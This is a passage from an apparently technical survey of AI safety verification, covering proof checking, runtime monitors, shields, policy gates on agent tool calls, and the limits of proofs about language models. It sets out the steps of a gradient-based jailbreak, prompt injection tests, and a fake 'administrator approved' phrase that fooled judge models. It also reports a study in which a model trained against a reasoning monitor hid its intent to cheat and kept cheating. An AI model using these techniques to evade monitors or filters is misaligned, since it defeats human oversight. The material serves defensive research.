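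The source of the multipliers does not matter to the check, because wrong ones fail to produce a contradiction. Multipliers with small errors can still produce one. If rounding in the verifier turned the third multiplier of the first leaf into 0.99, the sum would be 0.105 − 0.01x + 0.01b ≤ 0. Since x is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the left-hand side is at least 0.095, which is still a contradiction. The checker can do this arithmetic in exact fractions, so it adds no rounding error of its own.

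These proofs can be very long. Katz and colleagues' hardest reported ACAS Xu run needed 548,496 splits, which would give a tree with up to 548,497 leaves. With three linear conditions for each of the network's 300 units, a full proof would contain nearly 500 million multipliers and take up about four gigabytes. Checking it would be far quicker than the original search, which took 50 hours. Adding up the conditions at a leaf takes roughly one multiplication for each of the network's 13,000 weights, or about seven billion for the whole tree. A computer can do that many in seconds with ordinary arithmetic, though exact fractions are much slower. These rough estimates leave out the work of justifying the limits on an unstable unit's input, which the proof must also do if a leaf encloses that unit between two straight lines.

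Some of this length is unnecessary. If a leaf's certificate gives a multiplier of zero to the condition that a split introduced, the same certificate also works without the split. The proof can then omit the split and everything on its other branch. Suppose the verifier had split the case x ≤ 0 again by whether the second unit is active. The certificate with multipliers 1 and 2 does not use that condition, so it proves both halves and one leaf can replace two.

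Few verifiers produce such proofs today. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot certify the answers of other tools. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is for the competition to require a proof with every "holds" answer. In principle, tools that use bound propagation already compute much of what a certificate needs, because the weight β that Beta-CROWN attaches to each split is a multiplier of the kind Farkas's lemma describes.

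Invariants and barrier certificates for closed loops need the same treatment. They depend on the claim that no step leaves the set, which is also a claim that no witness exists, and often a network verifier has to establish it. Two tools gave incorrect answers on the competition's problems of this type.

### What an accepted proof still assumes

A proof that passes its checker is only as reliable as the checker. Developers can prove the checker correct in a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, but they must then trust the assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. The correctness proof must also cover the program people run. Murray proved in Rocq that a new certification method is sound, but the experiments used a separate certifier, written in Python, that has no such proof.

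The theory behind the proof must also be consistent, because contradictory axioms imply every statement, including that an unsafe system is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody can remove this assumption entirely. The risk seems very small for the standard foundations of mathematics, but axioms added for a particular project deserve a closer look. Murray's proofs add several axioms about how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and an appendix lists them all.

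A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal definition of safety is the right one, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This problem becomes more pressing as AI systems write more proofs. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, while Rocq checked the proof steps. Auditing the definition of safety is manageable when it is a distance between two images or a speed limit at a dock, but it is much harder for a language model, where people may not agree on what the bad event is.

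Finally, the model in the proof has to match the system in use. The pooling bug and the false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' certifier both came from a mismatch. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by fixing the precision and order of operations in the deployed software and having the verifier follow them exactly. *No Soundness in the Real World* also suggests fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits after the point and the rounding error has a known limit.

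## Monitoring and intervening while the system runs

A certificate covers a model of the system, so it can fail if the model leaves something out. A monitor checks the real system as it runs, and either reports violations or blocks the actions that would cause them. It only has to check the current run, which is much easier than checking every possible run in advance, and it works even if nobody can analyse the network inside. But its conclusions cover only what has happened so far.

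### Three verdicts

After each step, a monitor compares the record of the run with the requirement. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives it three possible verdicts:

- "false", if every continuation of the record violates the requirement
- "true", if every continuation satisfies it
- "?", in all other cases

The first two verdicts are permanent, because they already take every possible future into account.

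A monitor for a safety property normally returns only "false" or "?" (undecided). If the property requires x to stay below 1, x may do so for a million steps and still exceed 1 at the next. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that only an infinite run can satisfy such a property, and a monitor has only a finite one. The exception is a requirement that expires, such as a car not speeding in its first ten minutes. The monitor can return "true" once those minutes pass without speeding.

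A model of the system can also allow a monitor to return "true". Bollig describes a system that eventually either fails or recovers, and cannot fail after recovering. A monitor that uses this fact can return "true" as soon as it observes the recovery. A monitor for version A of the small example could return "true" at the start, because the invariant "x is at most 0.5" rules out every later violation. That verdict depends entirely on the proof, so it is only as reliable as the model used in the proof.

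### Monitorability

For some requirements, watching the system longer never helps the monitor reach a verdict. A property is monitorable if every record the system can produce has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict of "true" or "false". The table applies Bollig's classification to an AI agent that the monitor knows nothing about in advance.

| Requirement | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? | Monitorable? |
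|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a file | yes | no | yes |
| The agent eventually makes a backup | no | yes | yes |
| The agent's next action is a backup | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent keeps making backups forever | no | no | no |

Every safety property is monitorable. While a violation is still possible, so is a "false" verdict, because any violation would show up at some finite point. Once no violation is possible, the verdict is "true". Some runs still never get a verdict. For example, if the property is that an agent never deletes a file, the monitor stays at "?" forever when the agent deletes nothing.

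A requirement can also be partly monitorable. Suppose the agent's next action must be a backup, or else it must keep making backups forever. If the next action is a backup, the monitor returns "true". If it is anything else, no later record can settle the question. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) adds a "give up" verdict for such cases, so that the monitor can stop. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum, on which even the least useful monitors reach a verdict on some runs.

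These results assume that the monitor can observe everything relevant. In one of Bollig's examples, an error is invisible when it happens but always causes a visible change later. A monitor will therefore detect every error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. In another, runs with and without the error look identical, so no monitor can detect it.

### From reporting to blocking

A monitor that can block actions may prevent a violation instead of just recording it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which requirements a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program. In its first example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read yet", switches to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies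 the same idea to AI agents, blocking unauthorised network communication after an agent has accessed sensitive local data, even if each action would be acceptable alone.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from a finite record of a single run, so there must be some point at which the record alone justifies stopping. Two familiar requirements have no such point:

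- Confidentiality depends on comparing what the program does with what it would have done if the secret were different. The monitor sees only one of those runs.
- "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is a liveness property. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" has clear bad prefixes, but a monitor cannot prevent a violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe.

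Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, added that a computer must be able to recognise a bad prefix in time to prevent the harm. They describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can detect this, but by then two programs have access. To prevent the shared access, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

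A monitor that can wait until a program attempts a forbidden action can block it, even when predicting the attempt is undecidable. For example, no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can let the program run and block the write if the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle describes this as changing the execution instead of classifying the program. Monitoring also avoids the limit set by his time-limit theorem, under which an always-correct check in advance can take as long as the run itself.

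Changing the program can enforce requirements that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues describe a secret file whose existence untrusted programs must not discover. To check whether a program's behaviour depends on the file, a monitor would have to compare a possible run with the file to one without it. Instead, the system can give every program a directory listing that omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

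*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents that act through tools, such as functions for sending email or moving money. A gate examines each proposed tool call before it takes effect and can block it. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a requirement without ever blocking a compliant run exactly when the requirement is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets these conditions because the gate only has to keep a running total for each one. The requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation fails them, because the gate can't retract a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also block agents that were going to confirm.

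### A guard for version B

In version B of the small example, the network makes the system unsafe, because five steps of near-maximum disturbance can take x above 1. Suppose a guard sits between the network and the system. It can read x and the network's output u but not the coming disturbance, which may be as large as 0.4. It applies one rule:

if 0.5x + u + 0.4 > 1, replace u with 0

The set "x is at most 1" is now an invariant. Every run starts at or below 0.5. If x is at most 1 and the guard lets u through, the rule ensures the next state is at most 1. If the guard replaces u with 0, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. So x never exceeds 1, whatever the network outputs.

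With the guard in place, the violating run starts as before:

0.5, 0.65, 0.725, 0.7625, 0.83125

The network then outputs 0.325, which would take x to 1.140625. The guard replaces this output with 0, and x falls to 0.815625. If the disturbance stays at its maximum, x keeps falling towards 0.8 without reaching it, and the guard overrides the network at every later step.

The proof does not mention the network's weights, so it would be just as short for a network with a billion of them. It depends instead on the guard, the fallback action and the equation for the next state. If any of these is wrong, the system may be unsafe:

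- **The disturbance limit.** At x = 0.8 the network outputs 0.2, which the guard allows because the worst expected result is exactly 1. A disturbance of 0.45 would take x to 1.05. Using 0.5 instead of 0.4 in the rule makes the guard safe for disturbances up to 0.5, but it then overrides the network whenever x is above about 0.78 instead of 0.8. Beyond 0.5, even switching the network off permanently would not keep x below 1.
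- **The fallback.** Suppose the guard could only halve the network's output. In the run above, it would turn 0.325 into 0.1625 and x would reach 0.978125. At the next step the network outputs 0.9125, and even half of that takes x to about 1.35. The first intervention prevented an immediate violation but led to a state from which the fallback could not prevent the next one.

The guard also intervenes when it does not need to. At x = 0.82 it overrides the network because a disturbance of 0.4 would cause a violation. If the disturbance turns out to be 0.1, the network's output would have taken x to 0.79, which is safe.

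This rule is a control envelope like those in the aircraft proofs by Teuber and colleagues. A guard checks the rule at each step instead of in advance, so the guard also works with networks that would fail such a proof.

### Paths, timing and fallbacks

Such a guard gives no protection against actions that bypass it. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider points out that this can be hard to achieve even for the rule about sending messages after reading a file, because a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system. The monitored program must also be unable to alter the monitor's state or rules. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Kang and Kim recount, illustrates the risk of leaving an unguarded path from a supposedly isolated test environment to the outside world.

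The monitor must also detect danger early enough to prevent it. In version B, an alarm that sounds when x exceeds 1 is accurate but too late to prevent the violation. The guard works because it can calculate the worst result of an action before allowing it. For an aircraft, the last chance to avoid a collision may come many seconds before impact, so the guard has to predict further ahead.

Finally, there must be a safe alternative to the action the guard blocks. This is often easy for an agent that acts only through tools. Ray notes that blocking a call has no outside effect, so it cannot itself violate a safety property about outside effects. A physical system keeps moving while the guard intervenes, and an aircraft can't just stop. The fallback for such a system must be a controller that can keep it safe starting from any state in which the guard might hand over control.

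### Shields and backup controllers

A shield restricts the actions of a system that learns by trial and error. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state in advance, then blocks actions above a chosen risk limit during training. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, which still allowed some risk, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. In a second test, with a moving adversary, the shield assumed the adversary would make the worst possible moves and allowed no risk. The agent learned to avoid the adversary persistently.

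Calculating the risk of every action is practical on a small grid but not for a robot with continuous movements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead uses a backup controller and a model of the system learned from data. The shield lets the learned controller act only while the backup could still return the system to a verified set of safe states. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the shielded controller earned the maximum score and had no recorded violations. The theory guaranteed safety with a probability of at least 98%. A method that only penalised violations during training was safe in 91% of cases. Another method without a shield also had no violations, so the shield's main benefit on this easy task was the guarantee.

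On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, however, the same shield kept the robot safe for all 1,000 steps but intervened at every one. In effect, the backup controller balanced the robot and the learned controller contributed nothing. The paper concludes that the method depends critically on how good the backup is and how large a set of safe states it can verify.

Frequent intervention can also be a problem when the surroundings change. If a new obstacle appears on a robot's regular route, a shield may have to override the old controller every time the robot passes. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead repair the barrier certificate near the obstacle and change the controller there only if necessary. They also check that the robot stays safe when crossing between the repaired region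 and the rest of the state space. In tests on four tasks with five new obstacles, the method restored the proof every time and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. A robot already moving towards the obstacle would still need a safe fallback during the repair.

### Gates on agents' tool calls

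Language-model agents often work under written policies, such as an airline's rules on refunds and changes. Developers usually put the policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how well this works with a 26-billion-parameter model acting as a customer service agent in simulated conversations. They counted violations among the tool calls that changed something, such as a booking. Their system uses a language model to turn the policy into rules before deployment. While the agent is working, an ordinary program checks each call against those rules. The program relies only on what the user has said and what the tools have returned, not on the agent's own claims.

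| Setting | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Online shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but became more likely to complete the same task several times in a row. The size of the reduction in violations depends on how one reads the policy, because many violations were of a rule that the user must confirm each change. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. The counts include only violations of the clauses that Yu and colleagues wrote into their reference checker.

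A gate applies faulty rules as strictly as good ones. In an early version, the language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools, so no conversation could proceed. Yu and colleagues therefore check the rules automatically before using them. This check repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the proposed shop rules. They also replay the rules on old conversations. In a test domain, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of calls to one tool in successful conversations.

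Such checks cannot cover every rule language. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can always tell for a more limited language whose counters only go up. That language can still express spending caps and a rule that stops all messages after a user withdraws permission.

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such attacks, and compared their gate with Progent, which has a language model write new permissions for each task.

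| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The tests used only 16 different user tasks, so the difference between the two defences in the last column could be due to chance. Their results on attacks differ mainly because their rules come from different sources. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the request often does not name an account, so permissions based on the request cannot exclude the attacker's account. The bank's policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. But this rule also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only on the bill. And in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows.

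The gate takes microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an alternative in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change. The alternative made the average simulation take 74% longer.

### Judges that make mistakes

An ordinary program can compare an account number with a list, but it can't reliably decide whether an email contains private information. Many gates therefore use a language model as a judge. If the judge misses 1% of violations and an agent attempts 50, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the misses are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss only about one violation in a thousand.

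Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, using a standard statistical method to set a threshold for each judge. With a target of missing at most 5% of malicious requests, the resulting thresholds made every judge block every request. Each threshold was based on half the data, which included only 17 or 18 malicious requests, too few to certify a 5% miss rate however good the judge is. With a target of 10%, one judge missed about 1% of malicious requests but blocked 78% of ordinary ones.

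An attacker can make judges miss more often. Ray added a short phrase to malicious requests suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, eight of the 11 judges tested missed significantly more of these requests, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A threshold set on ordinary data therefore gives no guarantee against someone who can influence what the judge reads.

Gates also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent on 949 attacked tasks, first without a gate and then with each of two judges, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion.

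| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking most calls of any kind. The larger one blocked far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge, and 22 succeeded only with it. When a gate blocks one call, the agent may try another it would not otherwise have made, so recordings of an agent without a gate are not enough to predict how safe it will be with one.

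One way to limit the damage is to give the language model a narrower task. In *ActGov* (2026), it only labels facts about a call, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message, and fixed rules determine the decision. The rules are predictable, but a wrong label still leads to a wrong decision. Ray tested this kind of labelling on pairs of identical calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, only slightly better than chance.

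### Training against the monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning might catch a violation before it happens, but only if the model writes down what it is going to do. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed that training can weaken this kind of monitoring. They penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its task. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to keep the intention out of its written reasoning and went on cheating.

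Monitoring only the written reasoning would have made this look like an improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

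## Large language models: unclear specifications, size and open-ended interaction

A proof of safety needs an exact definition of the bad event. "Within 500 feet of each other" and "the output contains this password" are both exact. But most of the things people want a large language model never to do, such as help somebody build a weapon, have no definition that a program can check.

### Judges in place of a definition

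People would disagree about which texts are harmful, and the answer can also depend on facts outside the text. A paragraph on lethal drug doses, for example, may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in crisis. This difficulty is different from undecidability in Turing's sense. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, so a table could in principle list all the harmful ones, but nobody has such a table.

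Developers therefore often leave the decision to a judge model, like those in some gates on agents' tool calls. A judge is a program, so "the judge never flags an output" is an exact safety property, and a tool can search for violations of it or try to prove it. But this property differs from "the model never produces harmful output", and the judge's errors affect both the search and the proof.

Replaying an ordinary witness confirms the violation, but replaying one flagged by a judge only reproduces the judge's verdict. Suppose a tester collects a million outputs, ten of them harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags one harmless output in a thousand. It will flag about nine harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones, and a person has to read them all to find the nine. A search that tries to raise the judge's score makes this worse, because harmless text that the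 judge misclassifies can score as high as harmful text.

Certificates are weaker when the judge misses harmful outputs, because even a proof that it never flags anything would not rule out the ones it fails to recognise. Random tests allow a correction for these misses. If the judge flags none of 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the rate of flagged outputs is about 0.0003, and dividing by the judge's 90% catch rate gives a bound of 0.00033 on the rate of harmful ones. But the correction assumes that the judge still catches 90% of the harmful outputs that this particular model produces. If developers train the model until the judge stops flagging its outputs, the harmful outputs that remain will tend to be the ones the judge misses. Something similar happened when Baker and colleagues penalised a model for revealing its intentions.

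### Prompts, replies and tools

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters in its smallest version, but it is still a common test case for verification. It reads text in pieces called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts.

The model writes its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is a closed loop. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, so a bounded model check of it would need 200 copies of the network.

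Picking tokens at random also makes it hard to specify what a model must never output. Softmax, the formula that produces the token probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, apart from rounding. A model that samples from these probabilities can produce any text, so "the model never outputs this sentence" is false for every sentence. A useful specification must therefore either fix how the model picks tokens, for example by always taking the most likely one, or limit the probability of the bad event instead of forbidding it.

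Verifying an agent also involves state outside the network, such as files, web pages and other people's replies. A proof about the docking spacecraft can refer to all four numbers that describe its position and velocity, but nobody has a complete list of the variables that matter for an agent with a web browser.

### Searching through text

Search copes with all this better than certification does, because it only has to run the model. Projected gradient descent does not work directly, since a small step from one token usually lands on a point that represents no token. A common attack, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient only for suggestions:

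1. Add some filler tokens to a prompt that the model would normally refuse.
2. Compute how the likelihood of the forbidden reply changes with the embedding of each filler token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model.
3. Use these gradients to shortlist replacement tokens.
4. Run the model on a batch of prompts with one replacement each, and keep the best.
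5. Repeat from step 2.

Every candidate is real text, so a successful one demonstrates a violation that anyone with the same model and settings can reproduce. Attackers without access to the weights can have a person or another language model rewrite the prompt. Simple methods can also work, as Yu and colleagues showed in tests with hidden instructions.

Even harmless rewording can change a small model's behaviour. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym, which changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Any proof about such a model has to allow for these changes, even though they are not in themselves safety violations.

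### Boxes around sentences

The yearly competition for network verifiers includes a set of language problems called safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues describe how its proposers built the problems from two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot is human and the other about medical advice:

1. Take a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and reword it in several ways.
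2. Use a language model called Sentence-BERT to represent each version by an embedding of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Ask the verifier whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

The classifier has 128 hidden ReLU units and about 4,200 parameters. Two tools settled all 1,080 boxes in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 20 seconds per box. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes.

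Neither figure is a count of sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem the embedding gap. Every sentence has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so a dozen rewordings leave almost all of it empty. A violation may therefore lie at a point that does not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers a new sentence only if that sentence's embedding falls inside the box.

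A verified box can also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" It returned a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, not whether the listener is human. If that question's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

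Choosing another region around each sentence does not remove the problem. The table shows the highest share of regions that Casadio and colleagues verified with ERAN, a fast but incomplete verifier.

| Region around each sentence | Questions about being human | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 30 numbers may change by 0.005 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Each number may change by 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.7% |
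| Box around versions with changed words | 10.8% | not tested |
| Box around rewritten sentences | not tested | 59.8% |

Nearly all of the smallest regions are provable, but they contain few or no other sentences. The regions in the last three rows have similar volumes, so shape explains why the boxes did better than the cubes. A stronger verifier can also prove more regions. On one of the medical networks, ERAN proved 57.4% of the boxes and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 88.4%. But no verifier can close the embedding gap, because the gap depends on which sentences a region contains.

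The certificates also leave out Sentence-BERT, which is much larger than the classifier. It computes the embeddings before the verified part begins.

### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

Networks like GPT-2 are transformers, and their attention layers are harder to bound than the ReLU layers in earlier examples. An ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. An attention head computes how much each position in the text draws on every other position by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. If x is between −1 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x times x, although the product is never negative. *Robustness Verification for Transformers (2020)* introduced the first verification method for transformers and applied it to classifying the sentiment of short texts.

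Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep such products as polynomials instead of plain ranges. They also use the fact that a head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the computed bounds for three positions are:

- first position: 0.5 to 0.7
- second position: 0.3 to 0.5
- third position: 0.2 to 0.4

The first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. The first position therefore always gets the most attention, by a margin of at least 0.2. The ranges alone would allow the first two positions to tie at 0.5.

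They applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that other researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. For 60 prompts, they tried to prove that the most-attended position stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. Ordinary inspection of the heads had not revealed this difference. With changes of up to 0.002, neither head passed.

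According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The certified region therefore typically contains no real prompt of the same length except the original.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models (2026)* compares such distances with real edits for a toy text classifier. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance caused by a typing error, while 0.005 overlaps the distances between synonyms. According to the paper, even the larger radius does not certify against word substitutions, because a substitution moves one position in the text, whereas the certified region lets every position move at once.

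Zhang and colleagues also report results for GPT-2 from its input to its next-token prediction, which they believe is a first for a model of that size. These results are weaker than those for the first layer. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. A guaranteed allowance exists but is much looser, so the published results use an error estimated from samples and doubled for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But a sample can miss the largest error, so even the doubled estimate is not a proven bound.

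The computation required also rises quickly with model size. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each example took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%.

Ladner and Althoff use wider regions that include synonyms, but they verify one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot propagate such regions through a whole language model. At each layer, they build a region around the internal values that reworded inputs produce, so a proof about layer 6 does not depend on proofs about the first five. But the proof does not establish that every combination of synonyms produces values inside the region.

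Researchers use tools to translate a model's internal state into a short list of features with labels that people can understand. An auditor might block a request if the list mentions pathogens. In one example, swapping in a synonym changes the features for the word "culture" from growing a pathogen to life in an office. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, researchers could prove that a feature survives such rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features, even after retraining the tool to make it easier to verify. An auditor who relies on these features would therefore be using another imperfect judge.

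### A proof about the last step of a filter

Many chatbots have a separate filter that blocks harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to verify three such filters, which they had trained to recognise toxic text. The largest uses Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

They avoided the difficulty of analysing billions of parameters by verifying only the last step. There the filter multiplies the model's final internal values by weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. For any box of internal values, the lowest score is at a single corner, which takes one short sum to find:

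lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the box, wᵢ are the weights and b is the constant. With weights 2 and −1, a constant of 0 and ranges of 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, the lowest total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of about 0.62. A filter that blocks every score above 0.48 therefore blocks the whole box.

Kezins and colleagues defined harm by running 10,000 known toxic prompts through each filter and drawing boxes around the resulting internal values. They also fitted normal distributions to these values and calculated what share of each distribution the filter would block.

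| Filter | Accuracy on 200 test prompts | Blocks everything in the boxes? | Share of fitted distribution blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.0% | no | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | no | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | no | 80% |

The violations in the boxes are internal values that nobody can turn back into text, but they do not come only from parts of the boxes that contain no prompts. Some of the prompts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so simply running the filters on those prompts would have found violations in readable form.

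A successful proof would also have had a narrow scope. In a separate test with the Llama filter, a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23 of 100 new ones. A new point can easily fall outside the box in at least one of the space's thousands of dimensions.

The figures in the last column of the table depend on how well the fitted distribution describes toxic prompts, and do not cover an attacker who looks for unusual prompts. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's figure from 55% to 100%, but the filter then also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

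### Weaker guarantees for models of any size

Some guarantees can be established without analyzing the network's internals, so the number of parameters does not matter. However, these guarantees are weaker or require changes to the system.

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the commonest label. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and one label wins with probability p, which is greater than one half. Then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the result of the vote:

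R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change the vote.

The probability p must be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R ≈ 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R rises only to about 0.95. Because p is estimated, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and each answer requires many runs of the model. The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier, and Kezins and colleagues point out that the method requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs. The embedding gap also remains when the noise is added to embeddings.

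Another method, erase-and-check, works directly on text. It protects a filter against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The system runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to d tokens erased, and refuses the request if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt on its own, the system also refuses it with any ending of up to d tokens.

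This is a guarantee against every ending of up to d tokens, and its proof does not depend on the filter's weights. Checking a prompt with d = 20 takes 21 runs of the filter. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, 21 runs could raise the rate of false refusals to as much as 21%. Protection against tokens inserted anywhere takes far more runs. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, there are 166,751 sets of tokens to try erasing. The guarantee does not cover rewording, or harmful prompts that the filter misses even without added tokens.

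Random testing gives a third kind of guarantee, a statistical bound. The bound works for a model of any size but holds only for the distribution from which the test prompts were drawn.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed something much more ambitious in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside it
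- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a flat "never".

The aircraft proofs by Teuber and colleagues have the same three parts, with equations of motion as the world model and a minimum separation as the specification. Critics doubt that anyone can supply a world model and a specification for an AI system that advises people, writes software and designs experiments. No known equations predict whether a new DNA sequence would make a virus more dangerous, or whether a message will persuade its reader to commit fraud. The specification has the same problem as "harmful output", on a larger scale.

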